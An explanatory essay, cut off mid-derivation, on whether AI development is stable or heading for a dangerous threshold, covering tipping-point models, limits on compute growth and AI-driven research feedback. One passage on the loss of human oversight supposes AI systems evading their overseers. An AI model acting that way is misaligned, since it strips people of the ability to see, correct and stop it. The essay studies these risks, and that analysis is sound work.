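# Is AI development on a stable path or heading for a dangerous threshold?

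## What stability and threshold mean for AI development

Artificial intelligence (AI) development means building computer systems that do work that used to require human thought, such as writing software or proving theorems. Its main product is the *model*, a program whose behaviour depends on billions of adjustable numbers. During *training*, computers adjust these numbers repeatedly until the model predicts text well or scores highly on tasks its developers set. Training, testing and running models takes computing power, or *compute*, and only a few companies, the frontier developers, can afford enough of it to train the most capable models. A model becomes an *agent* when it carries out a task over many steps, choosing its next action and using tools such as a web browser or a code editor. *Alignment* is the work of getting models and agents to pursue what people intend. It is hard partly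 because training shapes a model's behaviour but doesn't reveal the reasons for it.

Some researchers think that present trends lead to a point after which events move much faster, escape human control, or become very hard to undo. Others expect ordinary constraints to keep AI development under control, because money runs short, firms take years to reorganise, and courts and legislatures catch up. In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) that AI had been advancing "drastically faster" since roughly that summer, chiefly because AI had begun to help build the next generation of AI, and that this could outpace people's ability to understand and control it. He wants AI companies, including his own, to slow down. Two days later, *AI leaders join call for a slowdown in new developments* (Gibson, 2026) reported that the leaders of other large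 AI companies had joined the call.

### The claim in four premises

The claim that AI is heading for a dangerous threshold joins four premises:

1. Present trends in AI do not level off at a safe point.
2. Continuing them carries the world across a threshold.
3. The crossing is hard to reverse.
4. Existing safeguards will not suffice.

All four have to hold. Someone who gives each an 80% chance, assuming the earlier ones hold, should give the whole claim about a 41% chance, which is far more risk than anyone accepts from a bridge.

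Keep The Future Human's *What happens if we build AGI on our current path?* asserts all four. AGI (artificial general intelligence) is AI that matches or exceeds people at nearly all mental work. The essay predicts that people will lose or give up control of it, that rivalry over it may well cause a world war, and that it will lead to superintelligence, AI far beyond human ability. It rightly argues that safeguards such as refusing to help build a bomb do nothing about mass unemployment or concentrated power, because those follow from uses that the provider permits and profits from. But the essay relies mostly on game theory and historical analogy, and each premise has opponents.

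Some sceptics expect the trends to flatten. In a survey of 475 AI researchers published in March 2025 by their main professional association, 76% thought it unlikely or very unlikely that scaling up current approaches would produce general intelligence, according to Brookings' *Are AI existential risks real and what should we do about them*. New approaches might still produce it, and systems that fall short of it might still have dangerous abilities. *Humanity in the Age of AI* (2025) goes further. It describes the intelligence explosion, in which AI compresses years of AI progress into months or less, as a sixty-year-old idea with no empirical validation, and the investment boom as a bubble in hardware that soon loses its value. The paper assessed the evidence from 2023 to 2025. Since then, frontier developers have reported that AI is speeding up their own research, which is not yet an explosion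 but is the mechanism the paper found no trace of.

A second camp accepts that AI capability will keep rising but doubts that this alone is enough to cross a threshold. *AI as Normal Technology*, an April 2025 essay by Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, classes AI with electricity and the internet as a transformative but "normal" technology. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, add that the speed of human and organisational change limits how fast society transforms. They also have concerns about safeguards, want serious institutional reform and call resilience the most neglected defence. They therefore disagree with the pessimists mainly about whether there is time to make these changes.

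Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks, rejects the idea of an irreversible threshold. He argues that every technological breakthrough has led to countermeasures, and that AI advances spread too quickly for anyone to keep a lasting lead. The computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy responds that past recoveries are no guide to extinction, because humanity could not recover from it. *Why They Disagree* (Koçak, Puranam and Truong, 2026) compares the two positions and finds that both men treat extinction as unacceptable and agree on what current AI can do. The two men differ on whether capability will increase gradually enough for safety work to keep pace, and on whether failures are recoverable.

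That pattern held more widely. Koçak and colleagues used language models to break down the arguments of guests on a long-running technology podcast into their premises. They then compared 7,477 pairs of conflicting arguments about existential risk, meaning the risk of human extinction or something equally final. Of the root disagreements, 40% were about causes, 26% about forecasts, 19% about present facts and 11% about values. These figures are uncertain because the guests are not a random sample of the field and software classified the disagreements. But if they are even roughly right, evidence could settle a good part of the disagreement.

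The premise about safeguards divides people who otherwise agree. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) defines an actor's *capability frontier* as the level of AI it has developed or deployed so far, and its *safety range* as the level it could develop or deploy safely. In these terms, development is safe only while the safety range stays above the frontier. Amodei (2026) thinks it can stay there. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, he holds that AI can be built safely and that a pause is neither feasible nor desirable. He wants slower development because he doubts that safety work will keep up at the present pace.

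### Three meanings of "stable"

People who call AI development stable may mean any of three things. One is a *steady state*, in which a chosen quantity stays constant. A savings account that pays 2% a year has a steady growth rate, even though its balance doubles about every 35 years.

Stability can also mean a *strategic equilibrium*, a set of choices in which no single actor gains by changing course alone. When everyone at a concert is standing, anyone who sits down can't see the stage, so everyone stays standing, even though the whole audience would be more comfortable seated.

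The remaining sense is *resilience*, the capacity to return after a shock. A sailing dinghy leans over in a gust and comes upright again.

AI development can be stable in one of these senses and unstable in another. Suppose the safety range starts three steps above the capability frontier and advances one step a year, while the frontier advances one and a half. The frontier will catch up in six years, even though both rates stay constant and a chart of either one would show nothing unusual at that point.

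Competition can also be stable without being safe. In the model of *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026), racing remains an equilibrium even when safety progress is almost as fast as AI development. No rival gains by slowing down alone, so they all keep racing while the gap between capability and safety widens. Conversely, if investors lost faith in AI and spending collapsed, the steady growth would end abruptly, but a resilient society would recover, as societies have from earlier crashes. Kapoor and colleagues mean this kind of resilience when they call institutions a source of stability in a turbulent period, so a smooth trend line can't confirm or refute their claim.

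### A ball in two valleys

The dinghy also shows what a threshold is. It rights itself if it tips up to a certain angle, but past that angle it rolls over. It is stable upside down too, so it stays that way even if the wind drops. The threshold is the one angle between these two stable positions at which the boat could in principle balance, though in practice it never does.

The usual picture is a ball in a landscape with two valleys and a ridge between them. A simple equation for it is

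*dx/dt = x(x − a)(1 − x)*

where *x* is the position of the ball and *a*, a number between 0 and 1, is the position of the ridge. The right-hand side is zero at 0, at *a* and at 1, so the ball can stand still at any of the three. Just above *a*, the right-hand side is positive and the ball rolls on to 1. Just below, it is negative and the ball rolls back to 0. With *a* at 0.4, one ball starting at 0.41 and another at 0.39 begin almost together and end in different valleys. The ridge is the threshold: a level beyond which a process behaves differently and may not return when the cause is gone. A milestone is something else. A model that passes a hard exam has reached a milestone, and passing need not change how anything behaves afterwards.

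A system can leave a stable state in two ways. A large enough shock can push it past a threshold, or conditions can change until the stable state and the threshold meet and the stable state disappears. *Predictive Assistance and the Temporal Dynamics of Exploratory Compression* (2026) describes both in a model of people who let AI do their exploring for them. While they still explore enough on their own, their capacity to adapt has two stable levels, one high and one at zero, with an unstable threshold between them. If their capacity falls below the threshold, it declines to zero even though the high level still exists. If AI takes over enough of the exploring, the high level disappears. Users may be finishing tasks faster throughout, so output is a poor guide to how close they are to the threshold.

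A system's starting point can matter as much as the forces acting on it. *The enrichment paradox* (2026) simulates human skill alongside dependence on AI. Over a range of conditions, people who start out skilled stay skilled and people who start out dependent stay dependent, even though they differ only in where they started. This is the mildest form of irreversibility, because the skilled state remains possible but dependent people don't return to it on their own.

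*Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability, From Model Risk to Systemic Risk* (2026) applies the idea to a race between AI capability and efforts to prevent catastrophe. The two balance at a single point, like a mountain pass. Disturbances die away in one direction and grow in another, both at a rate of 0.173 per unit of the model's time. A line through this point divides the possible starting conditions by outcome. If capability starts low and prevention strong, the hazard of catastrophe falls by twenty orders of magnitude. If capability starts high and prevention weak, the hazard grows explosively rather than settling into a second stable state.

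The valleys in all these models follow from equations their designers chose. *The enrichment paradox* does fit its model to the decline in average mathematics scores across rich countries between 2003 and 2022, but that decline has many possible causes. Nobody has measured such a landscape for AI development as a whole, and it may have no ridge or several ridges.

### Three candidate thresholds

The first candidate is self-sustaining acceleration of AI research. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) defines it with a reproduction number, like the one epidemiologists use for infections. Each round of AI-assisted improvement sets off a larger round if the number is above one and a smaller round if it is below one. Feedback can matter a good deal even when the number never reaches one. In one such scenario, AGI arrives about 2.7 years sooner than it would with no feedback. A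 burst of acceleration above one can also end as further improvements get harder to find, after which the pace returns to something ordinary but the capability gained stays.

Another threshold is the loss of effective human oversight, which is people's ability to see, understand, correct and stop what AI systems do. People might lose it because a system evades them or because they hand it over. Keep The Future Human describes a hypothetical chief executive whose rivals all use AI advisers that decide faster and better. The advice is so consistently good that the executive's job becomes clicking approval. No single click crosses the threshold, and going back would mean relying on people who are out of practice and accepting worse decisions than competitors'.

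One actor might also gain power that others cannot check. Forethought's *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* warns of an "extreme and hard-to-reverse concentration of power" and proposes, among other precautions, spreading data centres and the chip supply chain across democratic countries. Such power is almost irreversible by definition, since whoever holds it can block attempts to take it away.

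Faster AI research, loss of human oversight and unchecked power for a developer can occur separately. Research could accelerate for a year under close supervision and then stall. A developer with perfect control over its AI would have lost no oversight, and would be in the best position to gain unchecked power. Better alignment therefore lowers the risk of losing oversight, but it either leaves unchanged or raises the risk that a developer gains unchecked power.

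### Why some think the present cannot last

The AI argument builds on an older, more general argument that the present period cannot last, whatever happens with AI. Three texts make the older argument, each in a different way.

*This Can't Go On*, by Karnofsky, argues that economic growth cannot continue indefinitely. At 2% a year, the world economy doubles about every 35 years, and after 8,200 years it would be about 3 × 10^70 times its present size. The galaxy probably holds fewer than 10^70 atoms, and nobody could travel beyond it in that time, so each atom would have to support several economies as large as today's world economy. An economy that doubled every year would reach this limit in about 250 years, and one that doubled every month would reach it within 20 years. Karnofsky compares the world to passengers on a plane racing down a runway who are discussing how best to arrange their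 seatbelts. He sees three ways the present situation could end: stagnation, an explosion of growth that then hits its limits, or collapse.

The arithmetic is sound. Even *This can go on pt 1*, a rebuttal of Karnofsky's essay, agrees that 2% growth for 8,200 years looks unfeasible. Some readers objected that creativity can make life better without using more matter, which Karnofsky addressed at length in *More on "multiple world-size economies per atom"*. The more damaging objection was that the limit is too far away to matter, which he paraphrases in *Why talk about 10,000 years from now?* as "Call me in a few thousand years". He replies that, to an observer billions of years old, the current level of growth has only just begun. That is true, but it doesn't tell us when growth will end, and growth at today's rate could continue for many lifetimes without coming near the limit he calculates.

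In *The Precipice*, Ord's (2020) best guess is that humanity faced about a one in a hundred risk of extinction or unrecoverable collapse in the twentieth century and faces about a one in six risk in the twenty-first. He attributes the increase to humanity's power growing faster than its wisdom. He calls this level of risk unsustainable, since humanity will either reduce it or succumb to it within a few centuries.

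Even a constant risk of catastrophe adds up over time. If the chance of catastrophe in each period is *p*, the chance of getting through *n* periods is (1 − *p*) to the power of *n*. At a risk of 1% a year, the chance of lasting a century is 0.99 to the power of 100, or about 37%. At one in six per century, the chance of lasting a thousand years is 16%. Humanity has survived some 2,000 centuries, and Ord told AlterNet in *Why this philosopher fears we have a 1 in 6 chance* (2020) that it would hardly have survived 2,000 risks of 1% in a row. The odds would have been about two in a billion. Natural risks must therefore be far below 1% per century, but we have no such record to show that human-made risks are small.

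The one-in-six estimate is a judgement, as Ord says himself. *Critical review of The Precipice* disputes it and points out that roughly ten of its seventeen percentage points come from unaligned AI. Without those ten points, the chance of lasting a thousand years rises from 16% to about one half, which is still poor. The assumption that the risk stays constant matters more. If an annual risk of 1% shrank by a twentieth each year, the chance of never suffering the catastrophe would be about 82%, however long the future. In *The Precipice revisited*, Ord (2024) reviewed his estimates four years on and judged that the risk from climate change was falling and the risk of nuclear war had risen. Amodei objects to picturing AI as a roll of cosmic dice with a fixed probability of disaster, since the size of the risk depends on what people do. Ord similarly thinks humanity will probably make it through,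 because people cause the greatest risks and can reduce them.

Bostrom's *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* comes closest to describing a threshold. He pictures invention as drawing balls from an urn. Most balls drawn so far have been white (beneficial) or grey (mixed). A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it, and nobody can put a ball back. His example is a world in which anyone could set off a nuclear explosion with a battery, some metal and two sheets of glass. This happens to be physically impossible, but physicists in 1933 had no way of knowing that.

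Bostrom's hypothesis is that if technological development continues, it will at some point produce capabilities that make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless civilisation leaves what he calls the "semi-anarchic default condition". That condition has three features: states cannot reliably prevent crimes that nearly everyone abhors, no mechanism reliably solves global coordination problems, and motives vary so widely that a few people would destroy civilisation even at great cost to themselves. Devastation means the death of at least 15% of the world's population, or a fall of more than half in world output that lasts over a decade.

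Bostrom leaves open whether the hypothesis is true, and says that it does not imply doom. Protective technology can close a vulnerability, and a change in governance can stabilise the world before the worst happens. His general remedy is far stronger preventive policing and global governance, including, for some black balls, real-time surveillance of everyone. This is troubling because a government with that reach would be very close to having power that others cannot check, so avoiding one threshold can move the world towards another.

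### Unsustainable trends can end quietly

But an unsustainable trend can end without disaster. World population grew ever faster from about 1800 to the late 1960s, and in 1968 the biologist Paul Ehrlich predicted that the planet would soon fail to support it. The acceleration was unsustainable, but it ended because families had fewer children. Farmers also learned to grow more food, and the breakdown did not come. Ord himself quotes the historian Thomas Macaulay, who complained in 1830 about people who saw nothing but improvement behind them and expected nothing but deterioration ahead.

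AI may also plateau. CFG's *Advanced AI possible futures*, a set of scenarios for policymakers, presents this as a realistic possibility. In its scenario, automated research fails to drive rapid growth in capability, and AI settles into narrower systems built for particular uses. This would hurt investors and disappoint patients waiting for cures, but it would not be a catastrophe.

Whether a plateau in AI capability is safe depends on the level at which it occurs. If capability levels off before AI can do most AI research, acceleration will not sustain itself. But people will still be unable to follow what their AI agents are doing if the plateau comes after the point where they can keep up. The level AI reaches depends largely on how much further the supply of money, chips, electricity and data can grow.

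## How long growth in money, chips, power and data can continue

The computing power used to train a leading AI model has grown about fivefold a year since 2020, according to *Trends in AI* (2026), a dashboard from Epoch AI, a research group that measures the inputs and outputs of AI development. Developers achieved this by buying more and better chips and by training each model for longer. Ten more years at that pace would multiply the computing power of a training run by nearly ten million. Some input will run short long before then, and the important questions are which one, when, and how much growth will slow as a result.

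### Money

Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta pay for much of the build-out. Their combined capital spending, the money that goes into buildings and equipment, was about $410 billion in 2025, according to Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, Meta, and Amazon capex spending to hit $725 billion in 2026* (2026). Based on figures in Fortune's *Fears over $828 billion AI capex spending spree* (October 2026), they plan to spend about $740 billion in 2026, 80% more than the year before. If spending kept growing at that rate, it would reach $1.3 trillion in 2027, $2.4 trillion in 2028, $4.4 trillion in 2029 and nearly $8 trillion in 2030.

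Four companies would be spending $8 trillion a year, equivalent to about a quarter of US GDP, which is a little over $30 trillion. All private investment in the United States is currently less than $6 trillion a year. The data centres would also need too much electricity. A one-gigawatt data centre costs about $38 billion up front, according to Epoch AI's *The finances of AI*, so $8 trillion would buy about 200 gigawatts of capacity in a single year. The whole country uses about 500 gigawatts on average.

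The companies' own cash runs short first. Epoch AI fitted trend lines to the accounts of these four companies and Oracle from mid-2023 to early 2026. Capital spending grew about 70% a year and cash from operations about 23%, so on these trends spending overtakes cash from operations around the third quarter of 2026. To keep increasing their spending after that, the companies have to run down savings, borrow or sell new shares. The trends put Alphabet's crossing in early 2027 and Meta's in the third quarter of that year. *Big Tech has now committed more than $3 trillion to the AI build-out* (The Next Web, October 2026) reports that by late October 2026 the build-out had already pushed both companies' free cash flow, the cash left after capital spending, below zero. If spending growth slowed to 23% a year, matching the growth in cash, the four would still spend about $1.7 trillion in 2030,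 more than twice the 2026 figure.

Faster growth than that requires outside funding. The Information calls capital, rather than compute, the main bottleneck, and estimates that meeting projected data-centre demand in 2030 will cost about $7 trillion. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) reaches the opposite conclusion for the near term, based on one case. Anthropic announced a $50 billion building programme when its annualised revenue was below $9 billion, and investors have since lent nearly $50 billion towards the build-out. Broadcom, which supplies the chips, guaranteed most of the chip loans, but lenders also provided $4.5 billion without its guarantee, at 8.5% interest. Anthropic's revenue then rose about fivefold in five months. The case shows that lenders will back a developer before its revenue arrives, but because the revenue did arrive, it is unclear what they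 would do if it didn't.

OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, may test that. Its annualised revenue was about $50 billion at the end of November 2026, roughly the same as two months earlier, according to Wall Street Journal reporting cited in Fortune's *OpenAI's revenue growth rate is reportedly stagnating* (December 2026). OpenAI says it is growing rapidly. The Next Web's *OpenAI revenue hits $10bn a quarter as its adjusted losses widen* (November 2026) reported that the company took in $10 billion in the third quarter, almost three times as much as a year before. It also reported an adjusted operating loss of $10.9 billion, which means OpenAI spent about two dollars for every dollar it earned.

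Nvidia, the leading maker of AI chips, looks far healthier. It had sales of $115.8 billion in a single quarter, double the figure of a year earlier, and kept $65.3 billion as profit, according to Xinhua's *Nvidia's Q3 revenue surges 103 pct as AI demand drives growth* (November 2026). But Nvidia's revenue comes mostly from the companies building data centres. It shows that they are still buying chips, but it is little evidence of whether their own customers will eventually pay enough to cover that spending.

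The $3 trillion in The Next Web's headline is also ambiguous. It is Bloomberg's count of future commitments by the four companies and Oracle, including leases of up to 30 years and some items unrelated to AI. Commitments on this scale make a sudden stop less likely, but more damaging if it happens.

### Chips and memory

The combined computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter is growing about 2.5-fold a year, down from roughly sixfold in 2023, and Epoch AI finds that a dollar buys 49% more computing power each year. Dividing 2.5 by 1.49 gives growth in chip spending of about 70% a year, which agrees with the companies' accounts. If spending stayed flat, the computing power added each year would still rise by about half annually for as long as chips kept improving.

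Memory is the scarcest part of the AI chip supply. AI processors need very fast memory stacked close beside them, and Epoch AI estimates that this memory now makes up 63% of an AI chip's component cost, up from 52% in early 2024. The market researcher IDC estimates that AI orders and supply agreements take about half of all available memory capacity, according to Android Authority's *New report says your next phone could be up to 30% more expensive in 2027* (December 2026). If AI's use of memory grew 2.5-fold a year, in line with its computing power, it would take up the other half in about nine months, leaving none for phones or laptops. New memory plants take years to build. IDC expects phone and PC shipments to fall again in 2027, so memory supply is already a constraint and will probably remain one through next year.

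### Electricity

The largest AI data centres draw close to a gigawatt, enough for about a million American homes, and take roughly two years to build. OpenAI had 1.9 gigawatts in 2025 and forecasts "low double-digit" gigawatts for 2027, according to Epoch AI. If that means 12, OpenAI's power use is growing 2.5-fold a year and would reach 188 gigawatts by the end of 2030 at that rate. McKinsey projects 156 gigawatts for all data centres in 2030, according to The Information. OpenAI can't use more power than all data centres combined, so its growth has to slow by 2029 or 2030 even if it builds everything it plans for 2027.

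Construction is running ahead of at least one earlier forecast. Epoch AI once argued that larger sites would take longer to build, and expected Hyperion, Meta's giant site, in late 2029 or 2030. Its dashboard now shows Hyperion reaching the equivalent of 3.7 million Nvidia H100 chips by January 2028. Even so, growth is slowing. The computing capacity of the largest single site has doubled every seven months since August 2024, according to Epoch AI's *AI scaling*. Unless a bigger site opens first, going from today's record of 1.5 million to Hyperion's 3.7 million in 14 months means the doubling time will lengthen to about eleven months.

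### Text and training time

Models learn language from text, which developers count in tokens of about 0.8 words each. *Will we run out of data?* (Villalobos, Ho and colleagues, 2022) estimated that the largest training sets held about 10 trillion tokens and were growing 2.4-fold a year. The public web that search engines index holds about 510 trillion tokens. After excluding poor text and allowing for models to train usefully on good text several times, the paper estimated an effective stock of around 400 trillion tokens, forty times what the largest models then used. Training sets growing 2.4-fold a year would reach that size in a little over four years, which gives a median date of 2028 and a range from 2026 to 2032. At that growth rate, twice as much usable text would delay the date by less than ten months.

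Running out of text needn't halt progress. In *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) accept that internet data will grow too slowly to support the current rate of progress past 2028. But they point out that recent gains in mathematics and programming came from models generating their own attempts at a problem and learning from whether those attempts succeed. This works well wherever a computer can check the answer in seconds. In biology the check may be an experiment that takes weeks, so a shortage of text would probably make progress more uneven across fields before stopping it.

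Training runs have also been getting longer, by a factor of about 1.4 a year. A run much longer than nine months makes little sense, because a rival who starts later with better chips and methods will overtake it. Epoch AI expected the longest runs to reach that limit around 2027, give or take two years. Chan and colleagues say current runs last three months or more. If three months is typical of the largest runs, the limit is still more than three years away at this rate. Runs will reach it in 2027 only if some developer's runs already last six months.

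| Input | Growth per year | Nearest limit | When it binds on present trends |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capital spending | 70–80% | Companies' own cash | 2026 |
| AI chips | 2.5-fold | Memory | Already, probably through 2027 |
| Electricity | 2.5-fold (OpenAI) | New generation and grid connections | 2029–2030 |
| Public text | 2.4-fold | Usable stock | About 2028 |
| Length of training runs | 1.4-fold | About nine months | 2027–2029 |

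None of these limits stops growth entirely. Once training runs stop getting longer, the fivefold growth in training compute drops to about 3.6-fold, unless developers add chips faster to compensate. Once the leading developers can no longer take a rising share of the world's chips, growth drops to 2.5-fold, the rate at which chip sales grow. If spending on chips also levels off, growth drops to about 1.5-fold, which comes from better chips alone.

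In 2024, Epoch AI's *Can AI scaling continue through 2030?* concluded that training runs of 2 × 10^29 operations would probably be feasible by 2030. *Slowdown After 2028* puts the largest runs of 2024 at about 3 × 10^26, so reaching that by 2030 would take growth of about threefold a year. That is still within reach, but chip sales alone won't be enough. OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI would also have to keep increasing their share of the world's AI compute, which was only 20–30% in 2025. *Slowdown After 2028* forecasts that training compute will grow three to four times more slowly after 2027–2029, so that scaling up by as much as the field has since ChatGPT would take another 20 to 25 years. A drop from fivefold to 1.5-fold annual growth, for example, would be a fourfold slowdown, because compute would double every twenty months instead of every five.

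### Whether recent gains depend on ever higher running costs

A more immediate worry about money is the cost of running models. A developer trains a model once and can spread that cost over all its users, but it pays to run the model every time someone uses it. Newer models often do better because they work longer on each problem. If most of the recent progress came from this extra work, that progress would end when running an AI agent cost as much as the wage of the person it replaces.

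In *Are the Costs of AI Agents Also Rising Exponentially?* (December 2025), Ord found moderate evidence that the hourly cost of AI agents was rising exponentially, and that the trend measured by METR, an organisation that tests AI models, depended partly on unsustainable spending. METR reports each model's *time horizon*, the length of task it completes half the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled human. Ord used a METR chart to read off what each model cost to reach a given horizon, then divided by the length of the task. OpenAI's GPT-5 cost about $13 an hour on 45-minute tasks and $120 an hour on two-hour tasks. An older model, o3, cost $350 an hour at the limit of its ability, against $120 for a human engineer. Ord's data covered only a few models, and he warned that the OpenAI prices were estimates that might be several times too high.

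Redwood Research's *Distinguish between inference scaling and "larger tasks use more compute"* separates two reasons why running AI models can cost more. Suppose a model does an hour of an engineer's work for a tenth of the engineer's wage. If its successor does four hours' work for four times the money, it still costs a tenth of the wage, and the next model can take on longer tasks in the same way. If the successor improves only by spending the full wage on the same hour's work, another tenfold increase would make the AI more expensive than the engineer. Redwood Research suspects that progress in 2025 was mostly of the first kind, with exceptions such as the gold-medal results at the International Mathematical Olympiad. But its charts use invented data to illustrate the idea, so they can't show how much of the progress was of each kind.

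Falling prices are stronger evidence against a lasting cost problem. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) agrees with Ord that training often pays off by letting a model make good use of longer outputs. But Ord looked only at the best models of their day, and the performance they reached soon becomes cheap. Between April and December 2025, the cost of scoring about 27% on a very hard mathematics test fell roughly threefold. *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (Roodman and Bye, 2026) tracked the cheapest way to reach a given score on five benchmarks and found that the cost fell about 13-fold a year. The fall is fastest just after a level of performance is first reached and slows to 4.7-fold a year two years later.

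*The Price of Progress* (2025) found that the price of a given score was falling five- to tenfold a year while the price of running the newest models was rising three- to eighteenfold. Buyers who insist on the best model therefore pay more each year, even though last year's best performance is available for a fraction of its original price. If prices keep falling 13-fold a year, a task that costs three times an engineer's wage when AI can first do it would match the wage about five months later. At 4.7-fold a year, it would still take less than a year.

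Benchmarks overstate how good cheap models are, and investors may be subsidising the prices. But the subsidy can't explain much of the fall in prices. A company that spends two dollars for every dollar it earns could break even by doubling its prices, which would undo only about three months of a 13-fold yearly fall. So Ord's argument is a good reason to expect a lag between what AI can do and what is worth paying for, but not to expect the money for further progress to run out.

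### A bust, step by step

Suppose lenders lose confidence in AI in 2027. New orders stop first. Builders finish most of the sites already under way, because a half-built data centre earns nothing. Chip prices fall, and could fall a long way because more than half of Nvidia's revenue is profit. Unprofitable developers move chips from research to serving paying customers, which delays the next generation of models.

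The Anthropic deal shows who would bear the losses if a developer missed a payment. If Anthropic stopped paying, Broadcom could take over the lease or arrange a sale of the equipment, and would have to cover the senior lenders' remaining losses up to a reported $29 billion. The lenders of the last $4.5 billion would get what was left. For one of the data centres, Google could pay the missed rent and take over the lease. These guarantees would work well if one developer failed alone, but they look weaker in a general bust, because Broadcom and Google profit from the same boom and would be losing business just as the claims came in.

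After a bust, the chips would still exist, with new owners who paid less for them. *Humanity in the Age of AI* was right that such hardware soon loses its value, because at the present rate of improvement a dollar spent five years from now would buy about seven times as much computing power. That loss of value ruins the lender, but the chips compute as fast as before. If spending on new chips halved and stayed there, and chips kept improving at the same rate, the world would add about three quarters as much computing power in the first year as in the year before. By the second year it would be adding more than before the bust. *Since the end of (very weak) training scaling laws* estimates that a burst bubble might cut the compute behind the models of 2031 by a factor of three, from an optimistic projection of 200 to 400 times what today's models use. That would leave it around 70 to 130 times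 today's level.

A power shortage would work differently, because companies would still have money to spend. Finished buildings would sit idle until they were connected to the grid, and chips would go to companies with spare power. Operators would limit how much customers could use, as they already do when capacity runs short. Axios' *AI's compute wars* (2026) described paying Anthropic customers running into usage limits and outages, and Scientific American's *What is the AI compute crunch* explains how providers send easy questions to smaller models. Operators would then replace old chips with new ones that do more work per watt. Forecasts for OpenAI and Anthropic in 2026 show their electric power growing 2.5- to 3-fold and their computing power about fourfold, which implies about 33% to 60% more computing per watt in a year. Computing capacity could therefore keep growing on a fixed supply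 of electricity, but only as fast as companies replaced their chips.

In both cases growth slows but doesn't reverse. A trained model is a file, so a financial crash doesn't reduce what it can do. A bust could delay a threshold by some years but couldn't undo one already crossed.

### Whether better algorithms need more compute

Developers also find better methods that get more out of each chip, which might make up for slower growth in hardware. By an earlier estimate, better algorithms made language-model training 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023. To investigate where this gain came from, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, removed improvements from a small modern model one at a time and measured how much more computing power it needed to reach the same performance. Most improvements reduced the computing power needed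 by less than half. Together, all the improvements they tested reduced it by less than a factor of 10, and adding others from the literature still left the total for small models below a factor of 100.

The rest of the gain appears only when models are trained with a lot of computing power. The main source is the switch from an older design, the LSTM, to the Transformer, the design behind today's language models. The Transformer's advantage grows with size. In experiments by Gundlach and colleagues, it needed 7.9 times less computing power than the LSTM to reach a modest level of performance, and 29 times less to reach a better one. By extrapolating, they attributed 88% of the efficiency gains they could reconstruct (measured on a logarithmic scale) to this switch and to a better rule for balancing model size against the amount of data.

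*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) puts the difference into two formulas. Let *C* be capability, *A* the quality of the algorithms and *T* the training compute. The usual assumption is

*C = A × T*

so that doubling the quality of the algorithms doubles capability. The extreme alternative is

*C = min(A, T) × T*

where the smaller of *A* and *T* sets the limit. If both start at 10, capability is 100. Doubling *A* alone takes it to 200 under the first formula and leaves it at 100 under the second, because there isn't enough compute to exploit the better algorithms. If the second formula is close to the truth, a halt in compute growth soon halts algorithmic progress too.

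The same paper offers a less gloomy reading. Researchers may have found algorithms that do especially well at large scale because the industry was heading there. If compute had stayed flat, they might have looked for methods that work on a fixed budget, and found some. The falling price of achieving a given score gives this some support. Better chips explain only about 1.5-fold of the 13-fold yearly fall, which leaves nearly ninefold for smaller models, better methods and thinner profit margins. But many cheap models learn by imitating the output of large, expensive ones, so part of that saving also depends on someone having paid to train the large models.

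Gundlach and colleagues experimented on models with at most 29 million parameters, tiny by current standards, and the history they explain ends in 2023. I would therefore be overconfident if I put a figure on the effect.

If compute stopped growing, algorithmic progress would most likely slow for a few years, then partly recover as researchers turned to methods that suit a fixed amount of compute. The length of the slowdown would depend on whether useful experiments need ever more compute and on how much of the search for better algorithms AI systems could do themselves.

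## How AI research done by AI could feed on itself

In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), the statistician I. J. Good imagined a machine that far surpasses every person at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is an intellectual activity, so this machine could design a better one than people can, and that one could design a better one still. Good called the result an intelligence explosion and wrote that people would not need to invent anything after the first such machine.

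Good's argument leaves out how much better each machine would be than its maker. Suppose the first machine scores 100 on some test, the next adds 10 points, the next 5, the next 2.5, and so on. Every machine improves on the one before, but none reaches 120. An explosion needs gains that stay large from one machine to the next, or a time between machines that shrinks fast enough to make up for shrinking gains.

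Good's condition was also stronger than necessary, because a feedback loop can start long before any machine outperforms everyone at everything. Most technologies have such a loop. Faster chips, for example, have long helped engineers design faster chips. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* distinguishes an ordinary feedback loop from *self-sustaining acceleration*, in which AI keeps speeding up its own progress without any growth in human labour or training compute. AI research already has an ordinary feedback loop, and whether it can reach self-sustaining acceleration depends on how strong that loop is.

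### Around the loop

Chan and colleagues describe a loop in which better AI systems enlarge the effective research workforce, which then builds better AI systems. The effective workforce is the number of human researchers it would take to do the same work, so it grows as AI systems do more of the research and do it faster. To show why its size should matter, Chan and colleagues suggest that AI progress would probably slow dramatically if there were a tenth as many researchers today, or if they worked at a tenth of the speed.

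AI systems could greatly outnumber the thousands of researchers that frontier developers employ. OpenAI has enough computing power to generate about 10 trillion tokens a day, and AI models produce an average of about 500,000 tokens on research tasks lasting up to eight hours. That works out to the equivalent of 20 million researchers, though Chan and colleagues allow for a tenfold error in either direction. The calculation assumes that an AI system as good as an expert would need no more computing power than today's systems, and it leaves no computing power for paying customers. With a tenth of the chips, OpenAI could still run the equivalent of 2 million researchers.

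Improvements in software close this loop much faster than improvements in hardware. If a developer finds a way to run a model on half the computing power, it can almost immediately run twice as many copies on the chips it already has. A better chip design takes years to manufacture and install in data centres. The software loop also doesn't depend on suppliers, lenders or power companies, so the shortages that slow the growth of compute would not necessarily stop it. However, some software improvements require training a new model, which may take months and limits how fast the loop can run.

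### The growth equation

Let *A* be software quality, so that doubling *A* means getting twice as much out of the same computing power. Let *E* be research effort, counted in researchers or their AI equivalents. Chan and colleagues borrow an equation from the economics of innovation:

*dA/dt = A^(1−β) × E^λ*

The left-hand side is the speed at which software quality rises. Dividing both sides by *A* gives the proportional growth rate, or pace, which is easier to interpret:

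*pace = E^λ / A^β*

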